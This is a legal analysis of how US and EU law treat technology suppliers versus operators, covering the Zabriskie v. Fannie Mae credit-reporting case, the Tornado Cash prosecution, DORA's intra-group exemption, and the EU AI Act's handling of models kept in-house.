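In April 2008 Richard and Kristin Zabriskie sold their home in a short sale, meaning the creditor agreed to a sale for less than they owed. Fannie Mae would not buy a loan to anyone who had been through a short sale in the past two years or a foreclosure in the past seven. The Zabriskies' wait therefore ended in April 2010, but a foreclosure would have extended it to April 2015. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (9th Cir. 2019), lenders generated eight sets of findings when the couple later tried to refinance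 the mortgage on another house, and three wrongly reported a foreclosure.

Judge Robert Lasnik's dissent explains how the error arose. The credit bureaus described the short sale correctly in written remarks, but they also had to choose a payment code, and no code existed for a short sale. They chose different codes, including code 9 three times. Fannie Mae had programmed the software to report a foreclosure, or something close to one, whenever it found code 9, regardless of the remarks. Fannie Mae knew that the bureaus used the codes inconsistently.

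Two lenders rejected the Zabriskies, even though Kristin Zabriskie had told them about the short sale. The couple could not refinance between May 2012 and August 2013. They sued Fannie Mae under the FCRA, and the trial judge ruled that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency. A jury awarded the couple $30,000, and the court added about $721,000 in legal fees and costs.

### Who assembled the information?

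Fannie Mae appealed and won, two to one. In its first opinion, from January 2019, the Ninth Circuit held that the lenders had assembled and evaluated the information. They paid the bureaus for the credit reports, imported them into the software and decided when to run it. Nobody at Fannie Mae took part in producing any particular set of findings. The majority compared the software to a tool and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is performing the act, while "the tool's maker is not". It also relied on a 2011 report in which Federal Trade Commission staff said that a company selling software for processing credit reports is not a consumer reporting agency.

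Groups including the National Association of Consumer Advocates (2019) supported the Zabriskies' request for a rehearing. The court denied the request in October 2019, but the same two judges replaced their opinion with a narrower one that left out the tool argument. They assumed, without deciding, that Fannie Mae did assemble or evaluate the information, and ruled for it solely because of its purpose. They reasoned that a consumer reporting agency must specifically intend to furnish consumer reports, while Fannie Mae intended only to tell lenders which loans it would buy. The amended opinion stands, so the case does not establish that a software supplier never assembles the data its customers process.

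The majority also pointed out that an agency has to open its files to consumers and provide staff to explain them. Congress designed Fannie Mae to deal with lenders, not borrowers, so it was an unlikely candidate for those duties.

Lasnik thought Fannie Mae met both parts of the definition. The findings ran to five or six pages and covered the borrower's credit history, income and risk factors. They came with one of three recommendations: "Approve/Eligible", "Approve/Ineligible" or "Refer with Caution". He argued that Fannie Mae would have needed only two if it had just wanted to say whether it would buy a loan. "Approve/Ineligible" means that a loan is an acceptable risk but Fannie Mae won't buy it, which is useful to a lender mainly for deciding whether to lend.

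He also rejected the comparison with a tool. The software ran on Fannie Mae's network, and the license described Fannie Mae as the lender's "agent" in obtaining credit data. Bureaus paid Fannie Mae $1 for each report. In his version of the analogy, the customer says which gap to measure, and Fannie Mae points the laser, records the distance and sends back a report. He called the software-provider label a "smokescreen" and compared it to Uber's claim to be a technology company.

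Lasnik's argument about who operated the software is the stronger one. The American rule on health records avoids this dispute by expressly covering hosted software, but the FCRA has no such wording. Congress passed the FCRA in 1970, when a lender that bought a program would normally have run it on its own computer or on rented computer time.

The purpose test causes a different problem because a supplier can use its contracts to influence how a court sees its purpose. Earlier in 2019 another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, ruled in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* that Thomson Reuters was not an agency when it sold access to a database of personal records. The company had forbidden subscribers to use the database for decisions the FCRA covers, such as hiring, and had taken steps to enforce the ban. The ruling seems fair to a supplier that enforces its own terms, but it does little for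 the people in the database when a customer ignores those terms.

### What a borrower can do about the error

A lender that rejects an applicant generally has to give its reasons, so a borrower in the Zabriskies' position might learn that the problem is a foreclosure. The borrower could then get each bureau's report and find no foreclosure for the bureau to correct. In *Shaw v. Experian* (2018), a case about short sales, the Ninth Circuit had already ruled for a bureau and attributed the inaccurate reporting to Fannie Mae's treatment of the bureau's codes.

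The FCRA's accuracy duty also does not apply to the lender, which only received the findings. Lasnik agreed with the trial judge that if Fannie Mae was not liable, the couple had "no recourse". A borrower might still bring a claim under other laws, but the accuracy duty does not apply to whoever in the chain made the mistake.

A borrower can still apply elsewhere or ask the lender to assess the loan by hand, although Lasnik noted that most lenders reject an application after a "Refer with Caution". In 2013 Fannie Mae changed the software so that it recognized some short sales and lenders could set it to disregard a mistaken foreclosure. That change helped borrowers at every lender that used the software, and no lender could have made it alone. Fannie Mae's regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, can press the company to fix such faults, but that doesn't compensate borrowers who missed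 a year of lower payments.

In *McCalmont v. FNMA* (2017), a different panel of the Ninth Circuit had let a similar claim go ahead, but the ruling was unpublished and so did not bind later panels. In February 2019 a federal judge in California relied on the January opinion to reject another borrower's suit (Orrick, *District Court cites 9th Circuit, holds Fannie Mae is not a CRA*, 2019). That borrower also complained that Fannie Mae prohibited lenders from giving consumers a copy of the findings. If so, a borrower could lose a loan because of findings that neither Fannie Mae nor the lender would show them.

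The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau briefly moved toward a broader reading. In October 2024 it advised that companies selling algorithmic scores of workers could be consumer reporting agencies. That December it proposed a rule under which altering the content of consumer information would count as assembling or evaluating it. Turning code 9 into a foreclosure fits that description well, but a borrower would still have had to overcome the court's reading of "purpose". The bureau withdrew the guidance and the proposed rule in May 2025.

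Private lawsuits over the definition have continued. In January 2026 two job seekers sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for employers, arguing that it is a consumer reporting agency. An employer that uses a ranking to decide whom to hire relies on it much as lenders relied on Fannie Mae's findings, but Eightfold can't argue, as Fannie Mae did, that it was only describing what it planned to buy itself.

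### Who counts as a money transmitter

Under the Bank Secrecy Act's regulations, a money transmitter is someone who accepts money, or a substitute such as cryptocurrency, from one person and transmits it to another person or place. A transmitter must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and run a program to prevent money laundering. It must also report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more and, for transfers of $3,000 or more, record who is sending the money and pass that information along. Most states also require a license.

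The regulations exclude anyone who only provides the "delivery, communication, or network access services" that a transmitter uses. A telephone company does not become a money transmitter when a bank sends payment instructions over its lines. The regulations also exclude a business that moves money only as an integral part of selling another product or service. This exclusion resembles the treatment of software inside a turnkey package for medical practices.

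In May 2019 FinCEN applied these rules to cryptocurrency in guidance numbered FIN-2019-G001. Cryptocurrency networks such as Bitcoin publish every transaction, so some users want to hide the connection between the address that sends a coin and the one that receives it. FinCEN distinguished two ways of helping them:

- **An anonymizing service** accepts coins and sends them on in a way that hides their source. It is a money transmitter and has all the duties above.
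- **An anonymizing software provider** supplies a program that people use to do this themselves. It is not a money transmitter, because FinCEN regards the supply of tools as trade and not as money transmission.

Digital wallets store the codes (keys) needed to spend coins. To decide whether a wallet provider is a money transmitter, FinCEN looked at who owns the coins, where they are stored, whether the owner deals directly with the network, and whether the provider has "total independent control" over them. If spending from a wallet requires two keys and the company holds both, it can move the coins without the customer and is a money transmitter. If the company gives one key to the customer and keeps the other as a second approval, FinCEN generally does not treat it as one.

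The company could therefore stop being a money transmitter by handing over a key, while charging the same monthly fee. It could still refuse to approve a payment it suspected was criminal, but it would no longer have to watch for money laundering. No one else would take on that duty, since customers who move their own coins are not transmitters either. An exchange would still have to make its own checks when a customer later sold the coins for dollars, but by then the coins' origin may be hard to trace.

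FinCEN also addressed programs that run on a public network without anyone operating them. Writing such a program does not make a developer a money transmitter, even if its purpose is to move money, but using or deploying it to transmit money for others can. The guidance does not fully define the line between writing and deploying.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Roman Storm was one of three founders of Tornado Cash, an anonymizing program launched in 2019 on Ethereum, a public network that records transactions and runs software. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 units of Ethereum's currency, into a pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws the same amount to a new address. The code proves that the user made one of the deposits without revealing which one. If 500 people have paid into the pool, an observer sees 500 possible sources for each withdrawal.

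The founders never held users' secret codes. In May 2020 they gave up the ability to change the pools, so no one could freeze a deposit after that. They kept running a website that made the pools easy to use, and they held a large share of the project's tokens. From 2022, businesses that processed withdrawals for a fee through the site had to hold these tokens, which supported the tokens' price.

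In August 2023 federal prosecutors in New York charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. They said Tornado Cash had processed more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, including hundreds of millions of dollars for North Korean hackers. They argued that the website, the pools and the businesses processing withdrawals made up a single service, which the founders ran for profit and could have changed to keep criminals out.

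Storm's lawyers argued that he had written software and did not control anyone's money. They relied on FinCEN's guidance and argued that the Constitution protects publishing code as speech. Prosecutors replied that FinCEN's discussion of total control concerned wallets, not mixing services, and that it is possible to transfer something without controlling it, as a frying pan does with heat. In September 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges. She held that the criminal statute, which covers transferring funds for the public "by any and all means", does not require control.

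The frying pan is a poor example for the prosecution, since nobody would say that its manufacturer transfers heat. The website was better evidence, because in April 2022 the founders added a filter that blocked addresses under US sanctions, which showed that they could decide whom the site served. However, a blocked user with enough technical skill could still reach the pools directly.

The criminal statute covers a money transmitting business that lacks a required state license, has not registered with FinCEN, or moves money that the defendant knows comes from crime or will finance it. In May 2025 prosecutors dropped the registration part of the charge against Storm and kept the part about criminal money. They still had to show that Tornado Cash was a money transmitting business.

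On August 6, 2025, the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. In September, Storm asked Judge Failla to overturn the conviction. In March 2026, prosecutors asked to retry him in October on the two unresolved charges. Failla's reading of the statute does not bind other trial judges, so a developer elsewhere cannot be sure whether the same conduct is a crime.

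Another prosecution involved Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin program with a mixing feature. Its developers did not hold customers' keys but ran the servers that coordinated the mixing. In August 2023, FinCEN staff told prosecutors informally that the lack of custody suggested Samourai was not a money transmitter, but prosecutors charged the two developers anyway. Both pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and received sentences of five and four years.

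Operators that take customers' coins have a much weaker defense. Bitcoin Fog received deposits and paid out other coins. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of its operator, Roman Sterlingov (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*). The ruling addressed whether Washington was the proper venue and whether the evidence linking him to the service was reliable.

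### Justice Department policy and bills in Congress

In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixing services and wallet makers for what their users do, or for unwitting violations of regulations. Two weeks after Storm's conviction, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the criminal division, went further and said that writing code "without ill intent" is not a crime. He said the department would not bring new charges of knowingly transmitting criminal money against a developer whose software was truly decentralized, did nothing but automate transactions between users, and gave the developer no custody or control of users' assets.

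This policy gives developers limited protection. It did not stop prosecutors from seeking a second trial for Storm, and a developer charged with deliberately helping criminals could not rely on it. A later administration could also withdraw it and prosecute past conduct, generally going back five years.

Several bills would give developers firmer protection. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would exempt developers and service providers from money transmitter rules unless they can move users' assets on their own. Its wording became part of the CLARITY Act, a larger bill on cryptocurrency markets that the House passed 294 to 134 in July 2025. A separate bill, introduced in early 2026, would limit the criminal statute to people who control customers' assets. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Judiciary Committee objected to the developer provision because they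 thought it would make money laundering harder to prosecute.

The CLARITY Act then stalled when it lost a Senate vote on September 15, 2026 (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). The 49 to 50 vote was procedural, so the bill remained pending (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis was still defending it in mid-November (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). Unless Congress passes it first, the bill will expire on January 3, 2027, and supporters would then have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control (Daodu, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*, 2026).

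### Keeping the profit of a service while giving up its operation

The best argument for exempting software authors is that they often cannot do what the law requires of an operator. Someone who publishes a program cannot interview its users or report their transactions, and may not know who they are. The Zabriskies' lawyer conceded that Google or Microsoft would not have become a consumer reporting agency by writing Desktop Underwriter. If authors had an operator's duties, many would stop publishing general-purpose tools, including ones that mostly serve lawful users. People have ordinary reasons to hide transactions on a public network, such as keeping an employer from seeing where their salary goes.

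This argument is much weaker when the supplier stays involved. Fannie Mae ran the software, wrote its rules and could correct them for every lender at once. Tornado Cash's founders could not change the pools, but they ran the website and gained if more people used it.

| | Program the customer runs alone | Desktop Underwriter | Tornado Cash after May 2020 | Bitcoin Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Customer | Fannie Mae's network, when a lender asks | Ethereum runs the pools; the founders ran a website | Operator |
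| Who can change it | Customer decides whether to update | Fannie Mae | Nobody can change the pools; the founders could change the website | Operator |
| How the supplier gains | Sale or license fee | Fees, and better information about loans it may buy | Value of the founders' tokens | Fee on each deposit |
| Outcome | Usually no duty | Not a consumer reporting agency | One founder convicted on one of three charges | Operator convicted |

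Fannie Mae had more control over its software than Storm had over the pools, yet it escaped a civil duty of accuracy while he faces prison, so liability does not closely follow the supplier's control. The different statutes partly explain these outcomes, as does the jury's finding about criminal money, which has no equivalent in the Zabriskies' case.

ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange, openly restructured to stay outside the definition of money transmission. It used to trade with its customers directly and began checking their identities in 2018. In January 2021 it started sending their orders to automated exchanges that it did not run, and it dropped the identity checks. CoinDesk reported at the time that dropping the checks was the purpose of the change. That July its founder, Erik Voorhees, announced that the company would dissolve and hand its software to holders of its token. Customers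 could still swap one coin for another through a ShapeShift website. The company had given up its role as the other side of their trades, but nobody in the new arrangement checked who they were.

A test based on control also gives developers a reason to make software that no one can fix. Tornado Cash's founders gave up the power to freeze deposits, which made them look much less like operators and strengthened their legal defense, but it also removed the most direct way to stop some of the stolen money. A duty tied to the powers a supplier had when it released the software would reduce this incentive, but it would also apply to volunteers who publish a program and earn nothing from it. Lawmakers could exempt people who neither profit from the software nor run any part of the service, which would exclude those volunteers and still cover Fannie Mae.

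## Technology companies owned by the banks they serve

A bank can rent computing from an outside company or get it from a company in its own group. Lawmakers, including those who draft AI laws, have to decide whether an affiliate counts as a supplier. The American rule on health records leaves this unclear. Under EU financial law, a technology company that belongs to a banking group counts as a supplier, and the bank must manage it as one, but the company is exempt from direct supervision by EU authorities. American banking law has no such exemption.

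### Third-party and intra-group providers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, has applied since January 2025. It is meant to keep banks, insurers, exchanges and other financial firms running when their technology fails or comes under attack. The EU has about 22,000 financial firms, and a fault at one shared supplier can affect many of them at once.

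DORA defines a third-party provider of information and communication technology (ICT) as any "undertaking providing ICT services". A provider can count as third-party even if it is related to its customer. The services can go to "internal or external users" and include cloud computing, software, data analysis and data centers.

An intra-group provider is a company in a financial group that "provides predominantly ICT services to financial entities within the same group". The definition also covers services to banks in the same institutional protection scheme, in which separately owned banks, often savings or cooperative banks, agree to support each other in a crisis.

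The recitals confirm that intra-group providers are also third-party providers, on the reasoning that buying technology within a group should not be "automatically considered less risky" than buying it outside. A bank may have more control over a group company, which it can take into account when assessing the risk.

### The bank's duties toward either kind of provider

Before signing a contract, a bank must check that the provider is suitable, look for conflicts of interest, and consider whether the contract would make the bank too dependent on one company. The contract must be in writing and cover matters such as where the provider keeps the data and how it will help after an incident. The bank lists every such contract in a register, which its supervisor can demand to see.

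Stricter terms apply when the technology supports a critical or important function, such as processing payments. The provider must test its backup plans and let the bank and the bank's supervisor inspect its premises. The bank also needs a tested plan for moving to another provider or bringing the work in-house. It remains fully responsible for meeting DORA's requirements, whoever runs the technology.

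In March 2025 a firm asked the authorities to confirm that a group company has the same obligations as an outside provider that is not critical. They rejected the question, according to ESMA's *Clarification on DORA Compliance for Intra-Group providers* (2025), which therefore gives no official answer. DORA's recitals strongly support the firm's reading.

These duties may work less well inside a corporate group. A small subsidiary bank can have a contractual right to audit the group's technology company but may not be free to press a complaint or switch providers if its parent controls both companies.

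### Direct oversight of critical providers

The three EU authorities for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets can jointly designate a provider as critical. They consider:

- how much disruption its failure would cause
- how many systemically important institutions rely on it
- whether financial firms use it for critical functions, directly or through a subcontract
- how hard it would be to replace

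If a provider belongs to a group, regulators consider the whole group's services, so a cloud company cannot avoid designation by dividing its customers among subsidiaries.

One of the authorities then becomes the provider's lead overseer. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes, and it can impose penalty payments on a provider that refuses it information or access. A provider can reject a recommendation if it explains why, and the overseer can publicize the refusal if the explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national supervisors may require banks to suspend or end their contracts with the provider, according to Huertas and Schmidt in *ESAs publish first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Critical providers pay fees for the oversight, and those based outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months.

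Regulators can carry out inspections outside the EU only if the provider consents and the local authorities do not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though some of the companies on the list are EU subsidiaries.

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names the 19 companies the authorities have designated so far. By a rough count, six mainly sell cloud computing or software, including Amazon's cloud business and SAP. Five are consulting and IT services firms, such as Accenture. Three are telecoms companies, three supply financial data or banking technology, and two run data centers.

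The list does not include specialist AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

### A bank buys its data center company

Suppose a company runs data centers for 31 banks in several EU countries. It earns €40 million a year from one large bank and €60 million from the other 30. The authorities have designated it as critical. The large bank then buys the company, keeps it as a separate subsidiary, and ends the company's contracts with the other banks.

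| Duty | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps a written contract with the required terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bank lists the contract in its register | Yes | Yes |
| Bank has an exit plan, if the function is critical or important | Yes | Yes |
| Company gives EU overseers information and access | Yes | No |
| Company responds to their recommendations | Yes | No |
| Company pays oversight fees | Yes | No |
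| Company sets up an EU subsidiary, if based elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Who answers to a supervisor | Bank to its own supervisor, and company to the EU overseer | Bank to its own supervisor |

The last five rows change because Article 31(8) of DORA prevents the authorities from designating an intra-group provider as critical. EBA's *Exemption for Non-EU ICT Intra-group Service Providers*, an official answer to a bank's question, states that the article does not distinguish between providers inside and outside the EU, so the exemption applies to both.

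If the company supports a critical or important function, its contract with the bank must still let the bank's supervisor inspect it. The contract also stays in the register. A European bank that buys its technology supplier therefore does not hide the arrangement from its supervisor, whereas the FDA can lose track of an American laboratory that stops selling a test kit and runs the test in-house.

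In this version of the example, the exemption makes little difference. The criteria for designation concern disruption across the financial system, but the company now serves only one group. Unless that group is enormous, the authorities would probably have had little reason to keep the company on the list even without the exemption.

### Keeping the outside customers

The exemption matters more if the company keeps its 30 outside banks. It then earns 40% of its revenue from its owner and 60% from outsiders, so it does not serve its own group "predominantly" in the ordinary sense, and the authorities could continue to treat it as critical. Belonging to a financial group is evidently not enough for an exemption. The real list includes LSEG Data and Risk, which belongs to the group that owns the London Stock Exchange but sells data to firms throughout the industry.

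Suppose the owner moves another €50 million of its own computing to the company. The owner now accounts for €90 million of the company's €150 million in revenue, or 60%. If "predominantly" means more than half of revenue, the company becomes an intra-group provider and the authorities can no longer designate it. The other 30 banks still pay €60 million and depend on the company as much as before. This resembles a management company adding a receptionist to its package so that software makes up less than half of it.

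DORA's definition doesn't give a percentage or specify what to measure. By number of customers, the company would still mainly serve outsiders, since only one of its 31 banks belongs to the group. In the article, "predominantly" comes before "ICT services", so it could also mean that the company mostly supplies technology rather than other services. The company would then have been exempt as soon as the bank bought it. The recitals instead refer to companies that provide services predominantly to their own group, which makes more sense and is probably how a court would read the definition.

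The bank could avoid the question by merging the company into itself. Article 31(8) separately exempts "financial entities providing ICT services to other financial entities", and this exemption has no "predominantly" condition. A bank that ran the data centers itself could therefore earn most of the data centers' revenue from outside banks without risking designation. But it would also take on the company's debts and risks directly, which is a good reason to keep the subsidiary separate.

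If the company becomes exempt, each outside bank remains responsible for its own arrangements with the company and can use the inspection rights in its contract. National supervisors can also monitor a provider that matters to their country. But the outside banks lose the overseer that examined the company on behalf of the whole EU financial system, and a competitor now owns their supplier.

### The case for the exemption

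DORA justifies its intra-group exemption by citing "existing risk monitoring mechanisms at group level". Supervisors already examine a banking group's technology and can require the bank to fix a problem at its subsidiary. The bank can order the repair because it owns the subsidiary, whereas a small customer of a large cloud company can only ask for one. A second team of inspectors might find little that the group's supervisors had missed, and the group would have to pay for the extra inspection.

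This is a good argument for a company that works only for its own group. If it fails, most of the harm falls on a group that supervisors already watch. The argument is weaker for a company that earns 40% of its revenue from outside banks, because the owner's supervisor is mainly concerned with the owner. The drafters recognized a similar problem with banks that sell technology to other financial firms. They asked supervisors to consider, "where applicable", the risk these banks pose to their customers, but the request is in a recital and creates no duty for the banks.

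DORA exempts the whole company once it meets the definition, so a small change in its mix of customers can end EU oversight of everything it does. A narrower exemption, covering only the services a company provides to its own group, would have let the authorities oversee the outside business however large the internal business became.

### The American "as if" rule

The current text of the US Bank Service Company Act of 1962, in Title 12 of the U.S. Code, covers services that a bank "causes to be performed for itself, by contract or otherwise". A federal banking agency can regulate and examine those services to the same extent as if the bank were performing them itself on its own premises. The rule also applies to services obtained by certain subsidiaries and affiliates of the bank. The bank must notify the agency within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever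 comes first.

This rule treats the data center company the same whether it is independent or belongs to the bank. If the bank merges the company into itself, the agency can examine the work directly.

| Arrangement | Can EU authorities designate the provider as critical? | Can a US banking agency examine the service? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent company serves 31 banks | Yes | Yes |
| One bank owns it, but it mainly serves outsiders | Yes | Yes |
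| One bank owns it, and it mainly serves that bank's group | No | Yes |
| One bank merges it into itself | No, even if it still serves outsiders | Yes |

The American column assumes that the Act covers the service and that a federal agency regularly examines the banks.

A bank has little to gain from restructuring under this wording because the cost of supervision no longer depends on who does the work. Similarly, an "as if" rule would add roughly the same cost for the hypothetical diagnostic firm whether it licensed its software or bought the clinics.

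The Act is stricter in one respect when banks own the company, because agencies can use their enforcement powers, such as orders to stop unsafe practices, as if the company were itself an insured bank. They can also issue rules to prevent "evasions". The company may not unreasonably discriminate against a bank for competing with one of the owners. But it can charge that bank the full cost of the service, including a reasonable return, and refuse to serve it if comparable services are available elsewhere at a competitive cost. DORA requires a bank to look for conflicts of interest before it signs a contract, but this helps less if the bank's only realistic supplier belongs to a rival.

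### Limits of the American rule

The Act covers only "services authorized under this chapter", a phrase that Congress wrote with ordinary banking work in mind. Bookkeeping easily qualifies, but a lawyer could dispute whether a general-purpose AI model that a bank uses to write code does. The Act also requires someone to perform a service. If a bank licenses a program and runs it on its own computers, the agency can examine how the bank uses it, but the developer may not be performing a service for the bank.

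Whether the rule applies also depends on the customer. A company that serves only credit unions is outside the rule, because their federal regulator is not one of the banking agencies. When the rule does apply, it covers only the provider's performance of the service for the bank. An agency could examine how a cloud company hosts a bank's records, but it would have a weaker claim to examine the company's work for retailers.

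American regulators can examine the services that technology suppliers provide to banks, but they are not required to. A large bank may have hundreds of these suppliers, and no agency could inspect them all closely. In the EU, DORA requires a lead overseer for each critical provider, with an examination team and fees to fund the work. The American rule makes it harder to escape supervision by restructuring, but a given supplier may receive less attention than a critical provider does under DORA.

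### Whether banks have restructured

There is no public evidence that any bank has bought or reorganized a technology company to use the EU exemption. The bank that asked about providers outside the EU described a company already in its group. Its question shows that banks study the definition, but not that they restructure because of it.

Banks have also had little time to react, since the authorities published their first list in November 2025. Most of the companies on it are far too large for a bank to buy, and a smaller provider that gave up its outside customers to avoid oversight would usually lose much more than it saved in fees. A company that already works mostly for its owner has a stronger reason to keep its share of work for that owner just above whatever counts as "predominantly". Supervisors would be the first to notice such changes, because they can compare the banks' registers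 from year to year, but the registers are not public.

Some suppliers may even want to be designated as critical, and DORA lets them apply. Business Quarter reported that Marc Andries, who directs the authorities' joint oversight work, indicated at the Paris conference that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. Designation could reassure banks that are nervous about relying on a new supplier. But expressing interest does not commit the companies to anything, and they may change their minds once they receive an inspection request.

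## The EU AI Act: models sold and models kept in-house

The EU's AI Act covers an AI system even if only the company that built it uses it. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and power many of these systems, begin only when a company places the model on the market. The duties aimed at the most serious risks of advanced AI apply to models, so a developer that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house may have far fewer duties than one that sells it.

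### Systems, models and three definitions

The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model becomes a system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A chatbot is a system, for example, and the language model that writes its answers is a model. The Act's scope depends on three terms:

- **Placing on the market** means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time.
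- **Making available** means supplying a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.
- **Putting into service** means supplying a system for its first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". The definition does not mention models.

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, it lists only placing on the market.

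If the hypothetical diagnostic firm merged with its 100 clinics, it would remain a provider because it would be putting its software into service for its own use. But the merger might reduce its duties, because the Act generally treats medical software as high-risk only if an outside body must assess it, and some hospital-made devices are exempt from that assessment.

The Act requires little of most AI systems it covers. While preparing it, the Commission estimated that 85% of systems would face no requirements. An in-house tool that helps engineers write code is probably one of them.

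Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models generally have to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

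Tying the documentation to the market makes sense because a company that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know how the model behaves. There is less reason to tie rules on systemic risk to the market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks, and neither requires a customer. Developers also use models internally before they sell them. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites an early 2026 estimate by METR, an evaluation group, that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

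### What Recital 97 leaves outside

EU laws begin with recitals, which explain the articles but don't create duties. Recital 97 of the AI Act confirms that the duties for general-purpose models start once a model is on the market. It adds that if a provider builds its own model into its own system and then markets that system or puts it into service, the model also counts as placed on the market.

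The recital then exempts a company from these duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list uses that fall outside this exception among their examples of placing a model on the market. These are uses in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

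A model that a developer puts to use in-house therefore stays outside the model duties only if all of the following are true:

1. The developer is using its own model.
2. It uses the model only for internal processes.
3. Those processes are not essential to a product or service for anyone else.
4. They do not affect people's rights.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The results for some typical uses are roughly as follows.

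| What a developer does with a model it doesn't sell separately | Do the model duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Puts it inside a chatbot for EU customers | Yes, because the developer markets a system that contains it |
| Screens job applicants in Paris | Yes, because this affects people's rights |
| Checks every request that EU customers send to another model | Yes, if the service depends on the checks |
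| Writes code for another model on sale in the EU | Unclear |
| Summarizes its engineers' meetings | Probably not |
| Trains and tests it, but has not yet used it for anything else | No, unless the developer goes on to sell it |

The fourth row matters most for frontier AI. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model, A, to write most of the code for another model, B, which it sells in the EU. The developer could argue that A is not essential because its engineers could have written the code themselves, only more slowly. Neither the Act nor the guidelines define "essential". If the word covered only processes with no possible substitute, the condition would hardly ever apply, since people can do most office work by hand. A more sensible test seems to be whether the company actually relies on the process to deliver its product. On that reading, A is probably covered, and the exception will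 shrink as developers rely more on their models to build new ones. Anthropic, for example, has acknowledged using Claude models to help develop later ones.

The guidelines also define a model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, which gives it its general abilities, and includes everything the provider later does to the model. A developer that sells one version and keeps a stronger version from the same run therefore has a single model and must assess the risks of both versions. To keep a model outside the rules entirely, the developer would need a separate pre-training run.

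The Act's obligations can still take effect too late to protect a developer's own staff. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be before training begins. But a developer that does not plan to sell the model could argue that it is not a provider and so has no duty to notify. If it decided to sell the model after six months of internal use, it would then have to assess risks to which its staff had already been exposed.

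### Pistillo's four readings

The EU AI Act does not address internal deployment as clearly as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Pistillo's commentary examines four parts of Article 2(1) that might still cover internal deployment.

| Wording | Internal use it would cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Providers "putting into service" systems | A system that the developer's own staff use in the EU | Does not mention models |
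| Providers "placing on the market" systems | A system that the developer makes available to its own business in the EU | Stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" |
| "Deployers" in the EU | A system used by an EU developer, or by a foreign developer's EU staff | Deployers have fewer duties than providers |
| Output "used in the Union" | A system that runs abroad and sends its results to staff in the EU | Does not mention models |

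The text best supports the reading based on putting into service, because the definition expressly includes own use. But the system must be put into service "in the Union", and it is hard to see how a developer does that if its staff and computers are all in California.

The reading based on "placing on the market" is the weakest. Pistillo relies on the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity", which an EU deforestation law defines to include use in a trader's own business. He acknowledges that this reading would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The reading also conflicts with the Blue Guide, under which supply requires two legal persons. Pistillo cites the Commission's example of a model "used for internal processes" but leaves out the condition that the processes be essential to a product or service or affect people's rights.

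The wording on output works as an anti-avoidance rule. According to *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, lawmakers included it partly to stop organizations from sending EU data abroad for processing and bringing back the results. It also fits Pistillo's example well, in which a foreign developer runs an AI research system at home and shares its findings with staff in the EU. Under later Commission guidance, incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not be enough on its own for the Act to apply, but a developer that sends results to its own staff can hardly call their use unforeseeable.

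All four readings concern systems, and the Act may impose few duties on an internal research system even if it covers one. Pistillo relies mainly on Recital 97 to argue that the Act also covers the model inside such a system. A model needs tools, data and permissions to do useful work, so a developer normally builds it into an internal system. Under the recital, the model counts as placed on the market when the developer puts that system into service. Pistillo adds that if in-house models were exempt, the Act would cover internal systems built on weak, specialized models but not those built on the most capable ones.

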